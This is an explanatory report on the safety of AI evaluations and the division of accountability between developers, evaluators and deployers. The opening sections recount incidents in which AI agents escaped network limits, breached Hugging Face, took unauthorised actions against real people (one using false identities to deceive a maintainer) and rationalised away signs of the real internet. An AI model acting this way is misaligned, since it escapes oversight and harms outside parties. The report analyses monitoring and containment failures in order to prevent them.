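*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from the companies' reports. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it, first doing so on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed problems in late May and reported them, but the response was inadequate. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and four days later the agents were using it for messages again. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

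OpenAI had the records and the authority to stop the test. It had left out the safeguards used in its products, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since said its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face's security software detected signs of the attack but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first warning signs.

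OpenAI kept the work in one company, but the warning still did not get from one team to the people on another who could act on it. At Boeing, a worrying simulator result also failed to reach the people who could act on it, because it never left the company.

#### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took action against real people or organisations without permission, according to UK AISI. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to deceive the maintainer of a software project. The maintainer turned the agent away, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was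 harmed, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The institute knew about the connection but hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do with it. Its technical report, which Pinsent Masons summarises, lists this as one of five possible contributing factors. Some prompts also contained errors that left the agents with no permitted way to finish the task. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

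AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, because its network monitoring showed unusual traffic. It contained the activity within about an hour and published a report a week later.

#### Separation as a cause

| Test | Who ran the environment | Internet access | Time until someone recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises | A contractor | Open by mistake | About six months from the earliest known incident |
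| OpenAI's own test | The developer | No direct access, but agents got out | Nearly eight weeks from the first warning signs |
| AISI's exercise | A government evaluator | Open on purpose | Three days |

Such failures can happen even when the work is not divided. OpenAI ran its own test, which led to the largest breach of the three. All three tests gave a capable model with reduced safeguards a difficult hacking task, and none had a monitor able to stop the model as soon as it left the permitted area. An outside evaluator that watched its network made the quickest discovery, so monitoring seems to have mattered more than who employed the testers.

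Separation seems to have affected how the failure at Irregular happened. It let one company write a prompt about a network that another had built, and it made the contractor's environment easier to overlook. Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve its security in April, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

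Anthropic's two searches provide the closest thing to a comparison within one company. Its staff found configuration errors in the environments for its own recent tests. Models had used some of these errors, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. All four serious incidents among the 481 million transcripts came from the environments of its contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's own environments may have been better protected, or Irregular may have run a larger share of the long, realistic hacking exercises in which such incidents are most likely.

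Incident reports do not show whether separated testing fails more often than integrated testing. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, compared with fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's advanced simulations, but these figures are hard to compare because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted actions that did no damage. The reports describe one disastrous episode in OpenAI's own testing but do not give the number of similar tests that ended without incident.

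### Dividing the duty to prevent failures

*Deviant Machines* draws on crime prevention research to decide who should have stopped these incidents, assigning duties according to what each party can control. The developer is the "handler", who can restrain the agent through training, monitoring and rules for stopping a test. The evaluation partner is the "place manager", who controls the setting. Its duties include isolating the environment, stating what is in scope, configuring safeguards and monitoring the test as it runs. When a single agent goes beyond its permitted area, as at Irregular, Lemieux and Abouzeid hold the developer primarily responsible, with the partner sharing responsibility. They distinguish this responsibility from blame and legal liability.

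The main point of this approach, that a party should guard against what it can control, is sensible. The approach also keeps the developer responsible for how its model behaves when a contractor makes a mistake. Anthropic's changing view of its own incidents supports this. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The same open connection can therefore lead to more or less harm, depending partly on how the developer trained the model.

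This assignment of responsibility works less well for particular tasks. Lemieux and Abouzeid make the partner responsible for stating the scope, but Anthropic describes the prompt containing the false statement as its own. Lemieux and Abouzeid also list switched-off safeguards among the partner's failures, but Irregular could test a model without safeguards only because a developer had supplied one. By contrast, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta, treats the decision to reduce safeguards during evaluation as a matter for Meta's own governance, even though Meta had blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration.

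Sharing primary responsibility is also risky, because each party may assume that the other has checked. It would be clearer if Irregular closed the connection and signed a record of the test, and the developer confirmed this from inside the environment before the first run. Each would have to do its own check even if the other had already done one, and both should be able to stop the test. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention controls over partners in their general theory, but they don't include inspecting the partner's environment in their list of specific duties for developers.

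Their table also puts evaluation partners and deployers in one row. A contractor that runs thousands of simulated attacks controls the entire test setting, while a deployer such as the hospital with its drug-dose assistant controls only its own part of a working system and also has patients to look after.

The biggest omission from Lemieux and Abouzeid's analysis may be the contractor's role when several developers share it. They left out incidents known only from press coverage, and their cases include Anthropic's tests with Irregular but not those of Irregular's other customers. A contractor working for one developer has to test safely and report honestly to that developer. One with four customers should also have to warn the others as soon as it finds a fault that could affect them. Irregular did this within days, but apparently at its own discretion, and a contractor bound by strict confidentiality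 terms might hesitate.

### New conditions for outside tests

Some organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. On 31 August, Anthropic published the conditions it had asked all of them to accept. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also check the environment for weaknesses under close supervision and confirm that each task can be solved, because agents with an impossible task often look for a way around it. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that exceeds them and alert a person.

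Another condition is that prompts should give the model an instruction, such as not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. If the tester has set up the network wrongly, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told there is no internet has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own tests, and it has resumed outside evaluations on these terms.

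OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how the parties notify one another of incidents. For its own operations, it now requires staff to pause any suspicious activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, have people read more transcripts and publish a white paper on safe testing. Google says that Irregular has changed its testing processes.

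Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. Irregular argues that some threats can't be tested properly without internet access because real attackers use it, and AISI left it on for the same reason. Anthropic hasn't ruled out internet access, but first wants to establish with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. A test without internet access might miss a dangerous ability that the model would have after release.

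The new conditions also affect evaluators' independence. Developers now have a good reason to inspect an evaluator's test environment, ask for changes to its prompts and refuse access if the environment falls short. A developer could use the same powers to keep out a critical evaluator. A small non-profit may also struggle to pay for the constant monitoring that a large contractor can afford. OpenAI has proposed working on shared practices with government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. If such a group set the conditions and an outside body decided who met them, a developer could insist on a safe test without choosing which evaluators were fit to run it.

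## What happens to safety responsibility when another company deploys the model

After a developer releases a model, other companies build it into products that the developer's tests may not have covered. A hospital's drug-dose assistant, for example, might rely on a model that runs on another company's servers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that a vendor sells to universities and that uses Amazon's facial recognition. A student whom the software failed to recognise would complain to the university, which can't fix Amazon's model and may not know that the software uses it.

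Cobbe and colleagues argue that typically nobody controls the whole of such a chain, and that companies may know little about others even one or two steps away. Their paper is conceptual and has no sample of companies, so it explains how responsibility can get lost but not how often this happens. In the hospital's case, the work might divide like this:

| Task | AI company and cloud host | Hospital | What may have no owner |
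|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the model | Can test the assistant on its own records | The two together, if the hospital relies on the model's score |
| Safeguards | Train the model to refuse some requests; may add hidden instructions | Writes its own instructions and decides who has access | Conflicts between instructions that neither side can read in full |
| Monitoring | See traffic and outages | Sees errors and complaints | Tracing a harmful dose back to the request that led to it |
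| Withdrawal | Can change or end the service for everyone | Can switch off its own assistant | Warning other hospitals |
| Incident reports | Report faults they know about, where the law requires it | Reports harm to patients, where the law requires it | A model fault that looks like a doctor's mistake |

A contract could assign everything in the last column. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI services use standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, and that a customer often depends on its provider far more than the provider depends on it. A large hospital chain might negotiate a duty to warn, but a single hospital probably has to accept the standard terms or find another supplier.

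Central control over withdrawing a model has a safety benefit. If the AI company discovers a dangerous fault, it can stop the model everywhere within hours, whereas forty hospitals with their own copies would each have to act. The same control also lets the company replace a model that a hospital has tested with a different one.

### Why a model's test results may not hold in a product

The hospital can change how the assistant behaves without modifying the model. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each request, and other companies in the chain may add their own. *Position is Power* (2025) warns that these additions can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and that each organisation sees only what it wrote. If the AI company tells the model to keep answers short and the hospital tells it to list every relevant drug interaction, the model may leave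 some interactions out, and hospital staff would see the omission without seeing the instruction that caused it.

New data can have as large an effect. Suppose the developer's contractor tested the model on 2,000 complete patient records and found errors in 1% of its dose suggestions. In the hospital, a tenth of the records have a missing or wrongly labelled weight, and the model suggests the wrong dose for 20% of those. If it still errs on 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the published figure, although the model is the same and the contractor made no mistake.

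Giving a model tools can make its errors more serious. If an assistant writes the wrong dose in a draft letter, a doctor still has to read it, but an assistant that can place orders might send the same dose straight to the pharmacy. Further training changes the model itself, so the earlier test score is, strictly speaking, for a different model.

Combining tested parts can also produce a system that is less reliable than any one of them. If a speech recogniser, a language model and a dose calculator each work 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three work about 97% of the time. That figure applies only if each part receives the kind of input its testers used. If the speech recogniser mishears a drug name, the language model could receive an input that nobody tried. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees may fail when companies combine systems, and that different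 evaluators may have tested the parts against different threats.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a mismatch between security warnings about individual model files and the way applications use those files. A hospital may therefore be unable to tell from such a warning whether its own product is exposed.

The hospital could measure the difference by running the contractor's cases three times, first on the bare model, then with the hospital's own instructions, and then through its record system. This would show which step added the errors, provided the test included enough cases. With 200 cases, the hospital should expect about two errors from the bare model and six from the full assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 cases, it should expect about 20 and 58, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Someone qualified has to check all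 those answers, so it is tempting to save that work by relying on the developer's test.

### How engineers see their own responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, drawn from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or job. They acknowledged possible harms but nearly always expected someone elsewhere in the supply chain to deal with them.

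One engineer, who had assembled a translation system from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because it was open source. He also didn't think it was his job to address bias in the output, because his system was only a demonstration. He believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A researcher whose work was further from any product compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, whose customer might turn the pipe into a gun barrel.

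People closer to users accepted more responsibility, up to a point. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients said the company would not sell to just anyone, and he worried about depending on Facebook's headsets. But he was also glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers, and he wanted to be less involved in customer conversations.

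Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Modularity makes large systems manageable, and nobody could build a modern AI product without it, but it also lets engineers ignore what a part will do in somebody else's product.

The interviews date from 2022 or earlier, before companies began to sell today's general-purpose models on a large scale. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men. They recorded what people said about their responsibilities, not whether any safety checks went undone. The study did not focus on hospitals and other organisations that buy a finished service, so it is better evidence of why developers expect deployers to act than of whether deployers do.

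Later work largely repeats the diagnosis. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to tell where a failure occurred or who can repair it. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes gaps between providers, deployers and users among its nine categories of conditions that prevent accountability. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of industry studies, still calls for research on the full chain from model provider to deployer. The idea that responsibility gets lost between companies is plausible and widely shared, but researchers have measured it very little.

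### How many deployers monitor their systems

Williams and Scurrell (2026) write in *The Watchtower Imperative* that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and drift, which is a gradual change in performance as the world or the data changes. They put the share among small firms at 9%.

The figure comes from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI governance survey* (2025), which had 351 participants. Gradient Flow conducted it in April and May 2025 for Pacific AI, an AI governance company, according to MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025). Participants came through the two companies' newsletters, industry partners and online advertisements, so the sample wasn't random. People who read newsletters about AI governance are probably more interested in monitoring than most, which would make the true share even lower.

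The survey may also make monitoring look weaker than it is. Only 30% of the organisations had put generative AI into production, or about 105 of the 351 if each participant represented one organisation. Organisations with no AI system in use have nothing to monitor, so the figure is much less informative if it includes them. It is also about 18 months old, so it supports the claim that many deployers had weak monitoring in early 2025, but not a precise estimate for late 2026.

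In the same survey, 75% of organisations had a policy on using AI, but only 59% had dedicated governance roles and 54% had a plan for AI incidents. Williams and Scurrell also cite a 2026 study by Dolin and colleagues that is more relevant to the hospital than the general survey. It found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

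Monitoring will probably become harder as deployers give AI systems more freedom to act. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of supervising someone who acts on your behalf may not work for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. It uses the term "provider" for both the developer of a general-purpose model and a company that builds a complete AI system around someone else's model. Its strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and safety functions in regulated products.

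| Role | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, show that the system meets the rules before anyone uses it, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
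| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents | The same |
| Company that modifies a system | Take over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one or turns another system to a high-risk use | The same |

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set the high-risk dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In late 2026, the developer of a general-purpose model therefore already has duties under the Act, while most duties for companies that put the model to high-risk use are still at least a year away.

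A hospital that buys a finished assistant is a deployer. But if its own staff connect a general-purpose model to patient records and put the result into use under the hospital's name, the hospital is probably also the system's provider and would have to carry out the risk management and conformity checks itself.

Light further training is less likely to make the hospital a provider of the model. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Very few deployers could afford that. But computing power is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous, since a short course of training on badly chosen examples could change how a model behaves.

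A developer can limit the documentation it has to hand over by ruling out high-risk uses. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, noted that a draft of the EU AI Act would have let providers of general-purpose AI avoid some duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith in their instructions. The final Act has a narrower exception. If the original provider of a system has clearly ruled out changing it to a high-risk use, the provider needn't give its documentation to a company that makes that change anyway. A hospital that ignored the restriction would take on the provider's duties with less of the provider's information, although it would still be entitled to the general documentation for any model it built on.

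Kretschmer and colleagues also doubt the effectiveness of human oversight, which the Act makes largely the deployer's duty. People react slowly, and bad outcomes may be too rare to appear in a sample. If one suggestion in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who checks 500 has about a 5% chance of seeing one. The objection is weaker for the hospital, where an expert approves every dose, but a busy doctor who has seen thousands of correct suggestions may stop reading them closely.

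### Who should pay for harm

Many economists would place liability on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. The hospital could fix the confusion of pounds and kilograms for perhaps $5,000, while the developer would have to study every customer's record system to find such errors. But suppose the model gives wrong doses for one blood thinner. If the developer could repair that fault for $200,000, and each of forty hospitals could work around it for $20,000, the workarounds would cost $800,000 in total, so the developer should be liable under this rule.

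Dividing the loss equally can leave a fault in place even when repairing it costs less than the harm it causes. Suppose a fault causes an expected $100,000 of harm, the developer could remove it for $60,000, and the hospital can't remove it. A developer that pays half the damage would save only $50,000 by making the repair, so it leaves the fault in place.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the regulated user of the system primarily responsible. The EU's highest court already takes a similar approach to personal data. According to Cobbe and colleagues, it has treated several companies in a chain as jointly or separately responsible, but not usually for stages they didn't influence.

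After an AI system causes harm, it is difficult to establish what each party could have prevented. Kretschmer and colleagues propose assigning liability according to where bad data comes from and whether the system keeps changing. Their example of a stable system is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. They would hold the developer liable for failing to update the system if the country introduces a new plate design, but the car park's operator would bear the loss if a driver uses a fake plate. They would make the developer and deployer jointly liable for a chatbot that developers update constantly and that people try to manipulate.

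Kretschmer and colleagues argue that the company in contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technical ability or power to fix problems, and that quick fixes may need both companies. They would also bar developers from using contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful results to companies further down the supply chain, and would let developers escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about their inputs. The disclosure condition would give developers a reason to share information that they now have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Kretschmer and colleagues concede that too heavy a burden on developers could favour large firms and push development towards uses with little liability.

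Joint liability usually takes the form of joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect full compensation from any one of the companies at fault. A patient wouldn't have to prove exactly how a developer and a hospital should divide the bill, and could still collect in full if one of them was bankrupt. The rule is less certain to make the right company act. If the developer in the $60,000 example had to pay the patient everything but could then recover half from the hospital, it would have no more incentive to act than if the two had split the bill from the start.

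New laws differ on whether to divide liability between the companies involved. In certain discrimination cases, a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to each one's share of the fault (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, treats AI software as a product. It makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

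### Where jurors put the blame

Even a good liability rule depends on how courts assign fault, and people sometimes blame the AI system, which can't pay. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States online to act as jurors, each judging two of four short cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data. In another, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaked.

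The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

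In 71 of the 97 records where jurors had blamed the AI (73%), the victim's or user's share of the blame rose instead of the deployer taking on all of the AI's share. This count assumes that the deployer should take on the full share, but a juror might scale up the other three shares in proportion, which would also raise the victim's and user's shares. Measured against proportional scaling, a more lenient standard, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 records (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their view of who was at fault, but the higher one matters more to a victim whose compensation falls.

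Three participants in the manuscript case began with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers differed. The table applies those second answers to an invented case in which the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money.

| Second answer (victim, deployer, user) | Victim receives if each party pays only its own share | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
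|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, so the last victim still receives $15,000 less than the first.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend this form of liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, but jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay for everyone. The researchers explained different liability rules to the participants, showed them what each verdict would cost, and asked a third time. Few answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay (10 of 258 among participants who learned of a rule with such a threshold, and 3 of 131 among the rest). After statistical adjustment,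 the combined effect in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. Real jurors also hear lawyers and argue with one another, so the effect in a courtroom could be larger or smaller.

The experiment did not include the developer as a separate party, so it leaves out the question that matters most for divided AI work, which is how people would split responsibility between developer and deployer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that both are likely to be corporations and can settle their shares of responsibility by contract. That is doubtful for a small deployer on a standard contract. Several participants also wrote "developer" or "maker" when they meant the deployer, which suggests that people may not distinguish the two unless someone explains the difference. In a trial with both companies present, each could blame the other as well as the user and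 the victim.

### What the deployer knows and what the developer knows

The hospital can see how its doctors use the assistant, but it usually knows far less about the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the organisation that is supposed to manage a risk may never learn of it. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, it may not know that it has created one, or the risk may appear only when parts from different suppliers work together.

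More disclosure would help with the first reason but not the other two. A developer can't list a fault that arises from the hospital's own record system. But without revealing trade secrets, it can say which conditions its tests covered, announce version changes in advance and give the hospital a way to reproduce an old answer.

Deployers also have to send information back to the developer. Suppose a fault affects one dose suggestion in 10,000, and each hospital asks for 5,000 a year. A single hospital would encounter the fault about once every two years and would probably treat it as a one-off. Forty hospitals together would encounter it about 20 times a year. The developer serves all forty and could notice the pattern, but only if the hospitals recognise the errors and report them.

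The developer should share responsibility for safety with the deployer, even though the deployer knows the use best. If a hospital deploys the model, for example, the hospital should answer for its own instructions, data and staff, and the developer should answer for faults that recur across customers. For faults that arise between them, a contract could require the hospital to report each serious error with the request and model version that produced it, and require the developer to investigate by a fixed date and warn its other customers.
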